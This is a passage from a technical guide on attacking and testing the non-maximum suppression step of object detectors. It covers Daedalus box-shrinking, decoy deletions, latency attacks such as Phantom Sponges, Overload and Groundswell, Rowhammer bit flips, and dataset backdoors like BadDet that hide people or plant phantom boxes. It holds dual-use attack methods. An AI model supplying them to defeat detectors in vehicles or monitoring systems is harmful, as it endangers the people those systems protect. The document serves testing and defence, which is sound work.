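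$f_3$ takes the least computation because it needs only one area per box, while $f_1$ and $f_2$ would involve about 57 million pairs at each step with all of YOLOv3's candidates in one class. But $f_3$ is only an approximation, because shrinking separates only boxes whose centres already differ. Two equal boxes with the same centre have an IoU of 1 at any size. Squaring the area also gives large boxes much more weight. A box the size of YOLOv3's largest anchor covers 70% of a 416-pixel image and contributes a term of 0.49 to the average, whereas one the size of the smallest anchor contributes almost nothing.

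Wang and colleagues chose $f_3$ after comparing the three on ten COCO images. They counted a search as successful if it reduced the loss by a set fraction γ of its starting value. They call γ the confidence of the attack, which is unrelated to the detector's confidence scores.

| Objective | Time per image (s) | Success at γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, pairwise IoU | 2,376 | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
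| $f_2$, size and distance | 1,549 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| $f_3$, size only | 1,337 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% |

$f_3$ was the fastest objective, though 22 minutes per image is still slow. The success rates are harder to interpret because each loss starts from a different value and measures a different thing, so halving $f_1$ and halving $f_3$ may affect NMS differently. The comparison doesn't include the number of boxes that survived under each objective, which would have shown which one worked best against NMS.

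The size term may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues wanted to slow the detector down, so they raised the scores and ignored size and overlap. They recorded how many boxes entered and left NMS on YOLOv5s. The rows below describe the altered image with the median processing time at each IoU threshold.

| IoU threshold | Boxes entering NMS | Boxes leaving NMS | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
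| 0.00 | 20,579 | 550 | 3% |
| 0.45 | 24,000 | 2,250 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 24,345 | 12,504 | 51% |
| 1.00 | 24,381 | 24,381 | 100% |

For comparison, the unaltered image with the median time had 28 boxes before NMS and 3 after. At the usual threshold of 0.45, NMS removed over 90% of the altered image's boxes, but more than two thousand remained because the detector's grid spreads candidate boxes over the whole image. Chen and colleagues found no improvement from adding a size term to the objective.

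### What Daedalus achieved

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on YOLOv3 with COCO images and an objectness threshold of 0.5. They used ten images for each value of γ from 0.1 to 0.9, then a hundred images each at 0.3 and 0.7. One version of the attack limits the total size of the change (its L2 norm), and another limits how many pixels change (L0). The L0 version found no adversarial examples at γ = 0.9.

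The false positive rate, which Wang and colleagues define as the share of detections that are false, was at least 90% even at γ = 0.1 and reached 99.9% at high γ. YOLOv3 produced 812 boxes on a hundred clean images and 286,469 on the altered versions, or about 2,900 per altered image. The false positive rate is a poor measure of whether the detector still finds the real objects. If it correctly detects all eight objects in an image but adds 2,857 false boxes, the rate is 99.7%.

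Daedalus also reduced mAP from between 45% and 59%, depending on the settings, to between 0 and 17.8%. It fell to 0 whenever γ exceeded 0.2. The attack pulls the false boxes' scores towards 1, so they can outrank correct detections, and shrinks the boxes on real objects until they no longer match those objects.

In the L2 version of the attack, the average distortion rose from 97 at γ = 0.3 to 1,835 at 0.7 and 14,391 at 0.9. These figures are useful only for comparison with one another, because the two larger ones exceed 721, the greatest L2 norm possible in a 416-pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues describe the required distortion as imperceptible, which is plausible for weak versions of the attack, but the 99.9% figure comes from strong ones.

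Changing the IoU threshold made little difference. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 0.95, and the false positive rate stayed at 90% or more throughout. All of these values let through more duplicates than the common default of 0.45, and they did not test the lower thresholds, which are most likely to help. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), a later paper on adversarial training, includes lower thresholds and reports mAP on YOLOv5s under Daedalus of 12.7% at 0.30, 13.0% at 0.45 and 12.0% at 0.90, against 62.5–73.6% on clean images. A higher IoU threshold is laxer because NMS then deletes fewer boxes, although both papers in places describe it as stricter.

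Soft-NMS did not stop the attack either, because it too lowers scores only when boxes overlap. If A, B and C shrink to 10 pixels, they no longer overlap, so both the linear and the Gaussian rule multiply their scores by exactly 1. Wang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 100% for the L0 version at every γ, and for the L2 version when γ exceeded 0.2. They crafted the examples from a single randomly chosen image, but because the attack works by removing overlap, there is little reason to expect a different result on other images.

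### Transfer and printed posters

Daedalus needs the network's gradients, and Wang and colleagues expected it to transfer poorly between detectors with different backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). They therefore optimised a single perturbation against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, another single-stage detector with anchors. In the example images, this perturbation defeated NMS in all three detectors. Of the GitHub projects in their survey, 54.9% use one of these models.

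Wang and colleagues tested their attack only on the three detectors they optimised it against, so their results don't show that it transfers to unknown models. A project that uses the same public weights is exposed, but one that has retrained its model may not be. Wang and colleagues list attacks without any knowledge of the target as an unsolved problem. *Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 retest of attacks on NMS, found that they did not transfer to other models, even within the same family.

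Printed posters worked at close range. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes indoors:

| Poster (pixels) | Distance (m) | Horizontal angle | Vertical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 400 | 0.12–1.2 | up to 16.5° | up to 11.5° |
| 720 × 720 | 0.21–1.5 | up to 18° | up to 12° |
| 1280 × 1280 | 0.2–1.8 | up to 19.5° | up to 12° |

The demonstration used an inventory system that watches someone deposit a laptop and a monitor. The reported ranges of less than two metres are long enough for a shelf or a checkout, but too short for a road. No success rate is given for these ranges, so it is unclear how often a poster worked within them.

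### Defences and later tests

The obvious defence against shrunken boxes is to discard any below a minimum size. Wang and colleagues compared box sizes on clean and altered images and set the cut-off at 10^3.62. If this is an area in pixels, it corresponds to a box of about 65 by 65. On ten altered images, the filter barely changed the false positive rate or mAP, so Daedalus must have left enough false boxes above the cut-off to keep both measures nearly the same. Such a filter would also remove correct detections of small objects.

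Wang and colleagues then tried MagNet, a defence that passes the image through a network trained to remove perturbations. The false positive rate stayed above 60%, and the detector often misplaced or mislabelled objects in the cleaned images. MagNet can also flag an image when the cleaned copy differs a lot from the original, but the difference grew only once γ reached 0.5. They concluded that NMS was no longer secure and still lacked a defence.

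*Can't Slow Me Down* partly defends against these attacks by training the detector on perturbed images, so that background regions are harder to turn into high-scoring boxes. The table gives mAP for YOLOv5s on PASCAL VOC as the L2 limit on Daedalus perturbations rises.

| L2 limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 73.3% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 73.0% | 68.7% |
| 30 | 66.6% | 67.9% |
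| 50 | 41.1% | 62.0% |
| 70 | 12.8% | 50.3% |

The training lowers performance on clean images by 4.4 points and helps only when the attack is fairly strong. Daedalus hardly affects even the ordinary model at a limit of 10, so a report that it works or fails means little unless it gives the limit. The table has no box counts, so it doesn't show how many duplicates remained.

### When NMS deletes the correct box

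NMS can also fail by deleting a box that it should keep. If a sixth box, X, with corners at (130, 100) and (230, 200) and a score of 0.95, is added to the original five, NMS selects X first. The IoU of X is 0.54 with A, 0.67 with B and 0.39 with C, so at a threshold of 0.45 NMS deletes A and B but not C. C would have been deleted for overlapping A, but A is already gone, so the output is X, C and D.

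Lowering the IoU threshold makes this failure worse, while raising it lets shrunken duplicates through:

| IoU threshold | Output with X added | Output with A, B and C shrunk to 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | X, D | A, D |
| 0.45 | X, C, D | A, C, D |
| 0.60 | X, A, D | A, C, D |
| 0.70 | X, A, C, D | A, B, C, D |

To delete A, a decoy like X has to overlap it by more than the threshold *N*, so the detector still reports something nearby. If the two boxes are the same size and the decoy is shifted only sideways, it can be off by at most (1 − *N*)/(1 + *N*) of their width. This limit is 38% at a threshold of 0.45 and 54% at 0.30, which is enough to put a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

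Crowds are more vulnerable. If two people of equal size stand side by side and a decoy box covers both exactly, its IoU with each person's box is 0.5. Non-maximum suppression then deletes both people's boxes and keeps the decoy, so the detector counts one person.

An attacker may not need a new box. If A's score drops from 0.90 to 0.50, NMS selects B first and removes A. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), which attacks detectors that combine several sensors, describes this happening during a search, where NMS removes the top box as it loses confidence and keeps the next-best box instead.

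Soft-NMS helps here, at least in the Gaussian version. With σ = 0.5, X reduces A's score from 0.90 to 0.50 and C's from 0.60 to 0.44. A is selected next and reduces C's score to 0.18, so a display threshold of 0.25 leaves X, A and D. The linear rule does worse because it leaves C's score unchanged in the first round, as the IoU of C and X is below 0.45. C is then selected before A and reduces A's score to 0.14.

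Nobody seems to have measured how often an attack causes this kind of deletion. The nearest evidence comes from face detection. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, trained a patch to lower the scores of real faces, and the patch came to look like a face. On the easiest part of their test set, recall fell from 73.4% to 2.7%, and the detector gave the patches higher scores than the faces.

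The patch probably does not work as a decoy, although the result resembles the effect of one. It covers a quarter of the face's area, so a box drawn tightly around it has an IoU of only 0.25 with the face's box, too little for NMS to delete the face at the usual thresholds. Yang and colleagues attribute the missed faces to their lowered scores. A control experiment also suggests that decoys were not the cause. When they pasted an ordinary photograph of a face onto the real faces, recall fell to 38.3%, compared with 54.9% for a patch of random noise, but precision stayed at 98.4%, so there were hardly any false detections. A decoy box that deleted a face's box would itself remain in the output and count as a false detection.

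At IoU thresholds of 0.30 and 0.45, a rival training method did slightly better against Daedalus than the one proposed in *Can't Slow Me Down*. The paper conjectures that large, high-scoring phantom boxes were interfering with real objects, which suggests deletion by decoys. The result is consistent with this, since a lower threshold lets a decoy delete boxes that overlap it less. But the differences are only 0.5 and 0.4 points of mAP, and the paper did not examine which boxes NMS deleted.

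### Recording the test

A tester can distinguish these failures by saving the boxes before and after NMS. This test can use the same images and controls as the test for hidden objects.

1. **Lift the emission cap.** The default `max_det` of 300 would hide any higher count. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, make the same point about counts in the 2025 retest. Run the test once with the cap above the number of candidates and once at its deployed value.
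2. **Save the pre-NMS predictions.** Record the coordinates, class and score of every box that passes the confidence threshold, for every version of each image.
3. **Log each deletion.** For every box that NMS removes, note which kept box removed it and their IoU.
4. **Describe the survivors.** Record each one's area, its largest IoU with any other survivor of its class, and its IoU with the nearest labelled object. Survivors that lie mostly on a labelled object are duplicates or fragments, and those that touch none are phantom boxes.
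5. **Repeat NMS at other IoU thresholds.** Use the saved boxes and thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. The network doesn't have to run again, but NMS does, because the output at one IoU threshold is not always a subset of the output at the next. In the example with X, C is in the output at 0.45 and missing at 0.60.

The most useful number for each labelled object is its highest IoU with any box, measured before and after NMS. The table gives these values for the running example, assuming the object fills A's original box.

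| Case | Boxes before NMS | Boxes after NMS | Best IoU before | Best IoU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C shrunk to 10 pixels | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| X added | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A's score lowered to 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the network loses the object before NMS runs. In the last two rows, NMS deletes a correct box. The usual matching rule, an IoU of at least 0.5, would miss both deletions because even X has an IoU of 0.54 with the object. A threshold of 0.75 detects the deletion involving X, and the raw IoU values show both.

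Clean images and images with random noise need the same analysis, because greedy NMS deletes correct boxes in crowded scenes even without an attack. Only deletions above the rates for both sets count as an effect of the attack.

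## Testing whether the filtering can be slowed

An image that sends 24,000 boxes into NMS instead of a few dozen also takes longer to process. Some attackers want only this delay, and researchers call such an attack a latency attack. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second, so even a correct detection can come too late to brake. The attack may leave most of the original detections in place, so a test that measures only accuracy could miss it.

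### Why the time depends on the image

The network performs the same calculations on every image of a given size, so an attacker has little room to slow it. Shapira and colleagues first tried to slow the network with an earlier technique that makes fewer of its internal values zero, because some hardware can skip zeros. The technique failed on YOLO, where most of these values are already non-zero.

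NMS receives only the candidates that pass the confidence threshold, so its workload does vary with the image. The worst case, in which NMS deletes nothing, is quadratic, so the comparisons rise steeply with the number of boxes:

| Boxes entering NMS | Comparisons without any deletions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 8,400 (all candidates of YOLOv8 at 640 pixels) | 35,275,800 |
| 25,200 (all candidates of YOLOv5 at 640 pixels) | 317,507,400 |

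To slow code that works through the boxes one at a time, an attacker has to create many boxes and keep them apart. If the highest-scoring of 25,200 boxes overlapped all the others enough to suppress them, NMS would finish after only 25,199 comparisons.

GPU code usually works differently. A GPU is good at doing many identical operations at once, so the code computes the IoU of every pair first and decides afterwards which boxes to delete. Deletions then save little time. Chen and colleagues approximate the time as

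$$T \approx s\,(n^2 + mn)$$

where *n* boxes enter NMS, *m* boxes leave it and *s* depends on the device. By this formula, a flood of boxes that all survive takes at most twice as long as one that NMS deletes almost completely. The measured difference was smaller still. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, the median altered image took 200 ms in total with an IoU threshold of 0, and 245 ms with a threshold of 1, at which every box survives. The number of boxes had a much larger effect, up to a factor of 20 in tests with synthetic boxes. Below a certain number, which depends on the GPU, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

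Copying data also takes time. The last step, which goes down the ranking and deletes boxes, is sequential, so some implementations run it on the CPU and must first copy the comparison results there. With one bit for each entry in a full table of pairs, these results take up about a kilobyte for 100 boxes and about 79 megabytes for 25,200. *Can't Slow Me Down* identifies this transfer as a source of delay in NMS that earlier work had overlooked.

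The number of boxes doesn't fully determine how long an image takes, so a tester who counts boxes still has to measure time. In the Jetson tests, one altered image with 23,112 candidates took 122 ms and another with 24,778 took 278 ms, a far larger gap than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Phantom Sponges and its successor

Shapira and colleagues wanted one perturbation that would slow a whole video stream without disturbing the original detections. They minimised a weighted sum of three terms:

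$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{count}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{keep}}$$

$L_{\text{count}}$ measures how far the rejected candidates fall below the confidence threshold. In the five-box example, only E contributes, with a shortfall of 0.15. A box that passes the threshold no longer contributes to this term, so the search shifts to boxes that don't yet reach NMS. $L_{\text{area}}$ shrinks the boxes to reduce their overlap. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is small when every detection from the clean image still has a closely matching box in the final output.

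The last term competes with the first. On 500 driving images, with YOLOv5s, the results for two perturbations were:

| Images | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Weaker perturbation, trained to keep detections | 9,000 | 13 | 77% |
| Stronger perturbation, no such training | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18% |

Random noise of the same strength did not slow NMS. The perturbation that preserves detections adds phantom boxes near the sides of the image, where driving scenes contain few objects. PASCAL VOC images have no such regular layout, and the same settings produced only 3,000 candidates and an NMS time of 5.4 ms on them.

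On 15 driving videos, the stronger perturbation raised the average time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The whole increase came from NMS, which went from 3 to 40.5 ms, while everything else took 21.7 ms in both cases. Shapira and colleagues call the rise in total time per frame a 251% increase, but the new time is about 2.5 times the old one, an increase of roughly 152%.

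If NMS runs separately for each class, the attacker also has to choose a class. Twenty thousand non-overlapping boxes require about 200 million comparisons when they are all "car", but only 2.5 million when they are spread evenly over the 80 COCO classes. Code that shifts the classes apart and handles them in one run, as the Ultralytics function does, makes about 200 million comparisons however the boxes are spread, because it compares boxes of different classes too. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that aiming at one class greatly slowed the class-by-class version but made little difference to the single run.

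A perturbation computed on YOLOv5s did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, where ten or fewer candidates entered NMS. A perturbation computed on all three versions slowed all three, with between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates entering NMS. An attacker who can guess a shortlist of models therefore doesn't need to know which of them the target runs.

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the area term with the average IoU over all pairs of boxes. This targets overlap directly, but the code falls back on the area when the calculation needs more memory than the machine has. The headline result, a 550% increase in NMS time on YOLOv5s, matches a rise from 0.8 to 5.2 ms, which lengthened total processing by 49%, from 9.5 to 14.2 ms. The original attack had no effect with the same weights but raised NMS time to 7.5 ms with different ones, so the 550% is weak evidence that the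 new term is better.

Schoof and colleagues also found that resizing an image can weaken such a perturbation. In the case that reached 7.5 ms, 11,972 candidates entered NMS. That number fell to 4,404 when they stretched the altered images vertically by 5–20%, and to 1,435 when they compressed them by the same amount. A deployed system that resizes its camera images may unintentionally have a similar effect, so a tester should add the perturbation where an attacker could, before any later resizing.

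### Overload and Groundswell

Overload, the score-raising attack by Chen and colleagues, computes a separate perturbation for each image and focuses more on parts of the image that still have few boxes. On 1,000 COCO images, the median total time on the Jetson NX rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms for YOLOv5s (about 13 times as long) and from 11.5 to 128.9 ms for the smaller YOLOv5n.

The paper also gives a figure of ten times, which comes from a different test. There, images passed through a pipeline one after another, and the clean average was already 23 ms. With altered images making up a quarter of the stream, the average rose to 81 ms, and with nothing but altered images it rose to 230 ms. Chen and colleagues repeated the two extremes on larger GPUs:

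| GPU | Clean images (ms) | Altered images (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia A10 | 14 | 52 | 3.7 |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia Jetson NX | 23 | 230 | 10 |

The attack added 38 ms on the A100 and 207 ms on the Jetson, so the delay on a small device can be much longer than the delay measured on a desktop GPU.

On YOLOv8s, 8,313 of the 8,400 candidates reached NMS for the median altered image, so a stronger attack could add very few. On SSD, only about 300 to 1,000 did. SSD normalises its class probabilities to sum to 1, which Chen and colleagues think ties the attack's success more closely to the image and the class. They did not time either detector. The perturbations did not transfer between YOLOv5 models.

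Groundswell, which Xia, Gao and Shi present in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, again uses a universal perturbation. They noticed that a horizontal band covering the middle 30% of a driving image contains over 71% of the objects, so they left a middle band unaltered and perturbed only the areas above and below it. A wider unaltered band preserves more of the original detections but leaves less room for phantom boxes.

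Groundswell was compared on an RTX 3090, a fast desktop GPU, with Phantom Sponges, Overload and DetStorm, which was designed for a projector. Recall here is the share of the original detections that the detector still finds.

| Attack | Boxes entering NMS, YOLOv5s | Recall, YOLOv5s | Total time, YOLOv5s (ms) | YOLOv8s (ms) | YOLOv11s (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 100% | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
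| Groundswell, strongest | 19,000 | 18% | 41.4 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| Groundswell, widest band | 13,000 | 64% | 24.0 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| Phantom Sponges, strongest | 18,900 | 18% | 39.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 |
| Phantom Sponges, best recall | 13,300 | 63% | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Overload | 15,400 | 5% | 31.0 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| DetStorm | 19,800 | 2% | 41.1 | 16.8 | 20.8 |

At equal recall on YOLOv5s, Groundswell and Phantom Sponges cause nearly the same delay. Groundswell's main advantage is that it takes about 80% less time to compute. Xia and colleagues describe a more than 300-fold increase in candidates and about 250% more execution time, but Gu and colleagues note in their September 2026 survey of latency attacks that the figures in the table correspond to 188 times as many candidates and 172% more execution time.

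Xia and colleagues take 30 ms as the limit for highly automated driving. The strongest perturbations push YOLOv5s past this limit, but they also remove most of the original detections. On YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s, no attack reached 21 ms. The 30 ms limit is open to question because, as the survey by Gu and colleagues points out, the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the rest of the control system. Xia and colleagues suggest delivering the perturbation with a projector or a sticker on the camera lens, but they tested it only digitally.

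### Projectors, flipped bits and trackers

DetStorm projects light to create phantom objects optimised to survive several versions of NMS. According to Gu and colleagues, it increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. In the digital test by Xia and colleagues, YOLOv5s took 41.1 ms under the same attack. The two tests differ in hardware, in how they delivered the attack and in how much of the system they timed, so the 8.1 seconds should not be used as an estimate for NMS alone.

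An attacker can also slow NMS without touching the image. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring memory cells over and over. Thirty-one flipped bits in the model's parameters raised latency by up to 71.6 ms, which the paper gives as a factor of 20.4. Tests with altered images say nothing about exposure to this attack, because it works on ordinary images. (A backdoor can plant a similar delay during training.)

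Some delays arise after NMS. A tracker links detections across successive frames so that each object keeps its identity, and many trackers compare every new detection with every tracked object. A phantom box that matches nothing starts a new track, which usually stays in memory for several frames, so the work can accumulate, and SlowTrack exploits this. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that it slowed the tracking stage by an average of 453.8 times and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4 times. The survey also gives a crash rate of about 95% in a driving simulator, compared with roughly 30% for earlier attacks.

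In a separate measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack increased the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. Tracking accuracy fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so anyone watching the output would notice the drop. Tracking can slow down in the same way even when the detector has no NMS.

### Timing as a source of information

NMS takes longer with more boxes, so its running time can indicate how many it processed. Suppose a black-box attacker wants to hide the object under A in the five-box example. If a change to the image pushes C below the confidence threshold, the output is still A and D, so the attacker can't tell from the output that the change helped. But NMS now processes three boxes instead of four. If the attacker could measure that difference, they could use response time to detect progress before the object disappeared.

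According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, Biton and colleagues used this timing signal to improve black-box attacks. They hid objects from YOLOv3 with changes that were less visible than those made by an attack that relied on the output alone. They also used the timing to infer which data a model was trained on.

The timing signal is probably hard to detect on many systems. In the Jetson tests by Chen and colleagues, clean images with 40 and 47 candidates both took 16.4 ms, and one with 3 candidates took 16.6 ms. An attacker would need many measurements to find such small differences, and a network connection would add more variation. Sequential code is likely to leak more than GPU code, since its running time depends on which boxes delete which. A tester can check for the leak by timing images with known candidate counts from wherever an attacker would observe the system.

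### EVADE's objection

*Latency NMS Attacks*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, argues that attacks on NMS have little effect in realistic deployments and are, in their current form, "just fantasy". It introduces EVADE, a framework for judging whether an attack is practical. According to a survey by Gu and colleagues, the study tested the four attacks with public code (Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges) across 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms, 3 export formats and 3 datasets.

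The study found that the attacks did not transfer between models, and that the universal perturbations also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. The attacks still worked after models were converted between export formats, and Overload also worked on models that used 8-bit numbers.

The failure to transfer between models is well supported, since it agrees with tests by Shapira and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. As with Daedalus, this failure does not protect a project that uses public weights unchanged.

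EVADE's conclusion about hardware comes from timing NMS on synthetic sets containing different numbers of boxes, not from timing every attack on every platform. The study then worked out how many boxes would exceed an application's delay budget of 100 to 500 ms. With NMS on a GPU, no attack could supply enough. With NMS on a CPU, YOLOv5's candidates were enough to reach two seconds, while YOLOv8, with a third as many, stayed below 500 ms. The gap arises because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so a third of the boxes need only a ninth of the comparisons.

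### Why the results disagree

Comparing the measured times against the same deadlines resolves much of the disagreement. A 30-frame-per-second camera delivers a new image every 33 ms.

| Test | Total time under attack (ms) | 33 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoof and colleagues, YOLOv5s, 550% case | 14.2 | met | met | met |
| Xia and colleagues, YOLOv11s, strongest Groundswell | 20.9 | met | met | met |
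| Xia and colleagues, YOLOv5s, strongest Groundswell | 41.4 | missed | met | met |
| Shapira and colleagues, YOLOv5, video | 62.2 | missed | met | met |
| Chen and colleagues, YOLOv5s, Jetson NX, median | 217.8 | missed | missed | met |

All five attacks fail when judged by a 500 ms budget, but three succeed when judged by the frame rate. Only the Jetson result conflicts with EVADE's claim about GPUs, and only near the lower end of its range. Chen and colleagues analyse NMS as it runs on a GPU, so the claim can't safely be applied to every small device. Their result might still not hold for a Jetson with different software.

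The delay also depends partly on the number of candidate boxes. YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s had shorter delays than YOLOv5s in every attack that Xia and colleagues tried, and a model with 8,400 candidates can't produce the 19,000 boxes that caused the largest delays. Older results for YOLOv5 therefore overstate the risk for newer models at the same image size. A larger input increases the number of candidates, which reaches 33,600 for YOLOv8 at 1,280 pixels.

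Percentages add confusion because they depend on which stage the researchers timed. If a stage takes a share *p* of the normal total and becomes *k* times slower, the total grows by a factor of

$$1 + p\,(k - 1)$$

In the 550% case of Schoof and colleagues, NMS took 0.8 of 9.5 ms, so *p* is 0.08 and *k* is 6.5. The formula gives a factor of about 1.46, close to the measured 1.49. A large slowdown of a small stage can be harmless, although SlowTrack shows that it isn't always.

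Gu and colleagues conclude in the survey that a slowdown depends on the particular combination of attack, model and configuration, which seems right. They also say that the original papers left out the decisive settings, such as the image size, the confidence threshold and the version of NMS, but this is too harsh on some of them. Shapira and colleagues give both thresholds and the version of NMS they timed, and Chen and colleagues give the image size.

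EVADE also covers only one family of detectors, and it left out DetStorm, which has no public code. Its tests of defences counted the boxes that leave NMS, which doesn't measure how long NMS runs. EVADE supports the view that the known digital attacks are often impractical, but not the claim that NMS can't cause a missed deadline.

### Measuring the delay

In the *TrackFlood* paper, Gu and colleagues cite EVADE's warning as a reason for taking every measurement on the deployment hardware. A tester can do the same, starting with NMS alone:

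1. Fix the settings as in the test for hidden objects, and also record the version of NMS, batch size, hardware and power mode.
2. Time NMS on synthetic boxes, from 100 up to the most that the model can produce. Include a set of identical boxes, which NMS deletes at once, and a set without any overlaps.
3. Use the same clean, altered and random-noise versions as in the earlier tests, and compare each altered image with its own clean original.
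4. For each image, save the number of boxes that enter and leave NMS, the time of each stage, the total time and the recall of the original detections.
5. Repeat each measurement, and compare the deployed deadline with the total time.

The synthetic test can settle the question early. If the slowest result plus the time for the rest of the pipeline fits comfortably within the deadline, a flood of boxes from any attack is unlikely to make NMS miss the deadline on that device. The unexplained spread in the Jetson times is a reason to leave a margin. Later stages, such as a tracker, need separate tests. A slow result at the maximum number of boxes shows only that a delay is possible, so the tester then needs steps 3 to 5 to find out whether an attack can cause it.

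GPU work runs in the background, so the tester has to wait for it to finish before reading the timer, or the delay will be counted under the wrong stage. Repeated runs of one image measure the noise in the timing. They count as one attack, so the tester should reduce them to one value, such as the median, before comparing images. The tester should also check that the Ultralytics time limit hasn't cut a batch short.

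In their survey, Gu and colleagues recommend subtracting the rate of missed deadlines on clean frames from the rate under attack. If 2 of 1,000 clean frames are late and 450 of 1,000 altered frames are, the increase is 44.8 percentage points. The ratio would be 225, and it would be undefined if no clean frames were late. They also suggest reporting how late the frames are, the longest run of late frames and how long the system takes to recover.

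Recovery can take longer than the attack. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames per second, the system queues every frame, and processing takes as long as Shapira and colleagues measured on video. Normally each frame takes 24.7 ms, and the system keeps up. During a ten-second attack, 300 frames arrive and each takes 62.2 ms, so the system is about 8.7 seconds behind when the attack ends. It then gains only 8.6 ms per frame and needs another 33 seconds to catch up. A system that discards old frames avoids the queue, but during the attack it processes only 16 frames per second.

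## How a backdoor reaches the filtering steps

A backdoor alters what the network learns, whereas every attack described so far, apart from the flipped memory bits, alters the image given to a trained detector. The trigger alone then produces the scores that hide an object, create a phantom box or flood NMS, without any change to the filtering code.

Some attackers can only supply training images or labels, for example through a public dataset. Others control training and can rewrite the loss function. Published success rates often depend on which kind of access the attacker has.

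### Matching labels to anchors

During training, a matching rule compares the anchors with the labelled boxes to set the target output for each anchor. YOLOv3, for example, sets the objectness target to 1 for the anchor that best matches an object, leaves other close matches out of the objectness loss, and sets the rest to 0. The region proposal network (RPN) of a two-stage detector learns which anchors to pass on in a similar way. Because the targets come from the labels, anyone who can change the labels can change the targets.

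Suppose that a car fills box A in the five-box example and that A, B and C are candidates during training. Their targets depend on the car's label as follows:

| Label of the car | Target for A | Target for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | objectness 1, class "car" | none |
| Class changed to "person" | objectness 1, class "person" | none |
| Deleted | objectness 0 | objectness 0 |

Deleting the label affects all three candidates, because B and C were exempt only while they overlapped a labelled object. Training now lowers the confidence scores of every candidate that covers the car, which is what an attacker needs to hide the car.

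A few deleted labels would normally have little effect, since the training data also contains thousands of correctly labelled cars. But if the deletions always coincide with a trigger, the network can fit both groups of images by lowering the scores only when the trigger is present.

### BadDet's four attacks

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four backdoor attacks on object detectors. The attacker publishes a dataset with altered images and labels but has no access to training. Chan and colleagues used a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class. They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC and COCO, and counted a box as present if its confidence score exceeded 0.5. The success rates below cover both datasets.

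| Attack | Change to the labels | Images altered | Success, Faster R-CNN | Success, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated object | adds a "person" around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 96–98% |
| Regional misclassification | changes the class of objects that carry the trigger | 30% | 63–88% | 59–76% |
| Global misclassification | changes the class of every object in an image with one trigger | 30% | 47–62% | 49–76% |
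| Disappearance | deletes the labels of people who carry the trigger | 20% | 67–80% | 55–57% |

The generated object is a phantom box. These boxes had an average confidence score above 0.95, and more than 95% of them scored above 0.98, so raising the confidence threshold would remove many real detections before it removed the phantom boxes. NMS does not remove them either, because they are isolated from other boxes.

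Both misclassification attacks leave the box in place and change its class score. Relabelled boxes had average scores above 0.86 in the regional attack and above 0.8 in the global one. Chan and colleagues attribute the global attack's lower success to its only trigger being in a corner of the image, often far from the objects it has to affect.

In the disappearance attack, the detector still produces candidate boxes for the people it misses, but gives them low scores. People without a trigger had average scores above 0.75. Those who vanished had averages below 0.22, and more than 80% of them scored below 0.15. The test used a confidence threshold of 0.5, but most of them would therefore stay hidden even at 0.25. The trigger hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors without the backdoor, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

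mAP barely registers this attack. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, the average precision for "person" was 76.6% on clean images and 27.1% on images with triggers, but mAP fell only from 76.7% to 74.5%, because it averages over 20 classes and the other 19 were almost unaffected.

### Teaching the network that a trigger is background

An inspector can spot a deleted label by comparing the image with its list of objects. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, avoided this by leaving every label correct and changing only the images. They placed the trigger in background areas, where the targets are 0 anyway. The part of the YOLO loss that makes this work is the no-object term:

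$$L_{noobj} = \lambda_{noobj} \sum_{i \in U} (\hat{C}_i - 0)^2$$

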